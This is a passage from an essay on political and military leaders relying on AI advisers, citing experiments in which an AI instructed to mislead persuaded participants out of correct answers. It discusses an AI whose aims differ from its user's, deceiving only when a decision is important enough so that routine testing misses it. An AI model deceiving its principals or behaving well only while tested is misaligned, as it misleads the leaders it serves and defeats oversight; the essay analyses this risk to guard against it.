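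Stalin also had a strong reason to learn, because defeat would have ended his rule and probably his life, although for most of the war others suffered for his mistakes first. An officer who approves a target on a screen is usually far from the people harmed if it is the wrong one. The stakes in the experiments were tiny. Li and Steyvers paid a cent for each correct answer, up to 50 cents, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course. People with more to lose might check advice more carefully, though they might also rely on it so that they have something to blame.

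A general who gave bad advice risked his career, so he had reason both to be careful and to hide bad news. Nobody can hold an AI model responsible in that way. The responsibility falls on the people who build it, buy it and approve its recommendations, and each of them may assume that another has checked.

### The danger of deferring too readily

Leaders with AI advisers may be more prone to accepting bad advice than to rejecting good advice, as Stalin did at Kiev. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers who tried to persuade participants in the same kind of conversation. People trusted the AI 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent, and a good record raised trust in the AI more than trust in the humans. If trust in an AI starts high and falls only when people see errors, a leader who never learns the results of its advice will go on trusting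 it.

A good record can also win trust for an adviser whose aims differ from the leader's. At the end of the third experiment, the AI tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were confident in. It persuaded 67 per cent of those who had been shown that its four previous answers were correct, and 38 per cent of those who had received equally accurate answers without being told so.

People were also bad at recognising why an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, participants with the always-wrong AI noticed that it was unreliable but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. The researchers had instructed it to mislead participants. The difference matters to a leader because honest mistakes are scattered, whereas a deceptive adviser can choose when to deceive. An AI's aims might differ from the leader's because its training went wrong, its maker had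 other interests, or an enemy had tampered with it. If it gave good advice until a decision was important enough, 500 routine test cases would not reveal the problem. Dictators fear the same of an able subordinate, whose usefulness in war also makes him more dangerous.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger to real leaders. The participants were students who usually talked to the AI for only a minute or two about puzzles designed to be difficult, while leaders have staffs and more time. The West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they could check the answer against a picture. A head of government can't do that when asking whether an enemy will attack next month.

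Another reply is that humans keep the last word. Cohen's leaders had it too, and it was valuable because they had questioned their advisers hard. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests that questioning an AI may not protect a leader in the same way. The AI argued for a false answer in a full conversation or simply stated in a bare message that the answer was correct. The conversations persuaded 42 per cent of participants and the bare message 17 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the quality of the AI's arguments, but participants who could ask questions were misled more often. A leader would probably do better to put his questions about the AI's advice to people who have their own information and no stake in the AI being right.

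The best safeguard is for a leader to let an AI settle the kinds of matters on which it has been tested, where results come quickly and mistakes can be corrected, but to withhold the same trust on rare and irreversible decisions, however good its record. This limits what a deceptive adviser could gain by behaving well for a long time. But if the AI is the better judge of the rare decisions, the rule will sometimes make the leader reject good advice when it matters most, as Stalin did in September 1941.
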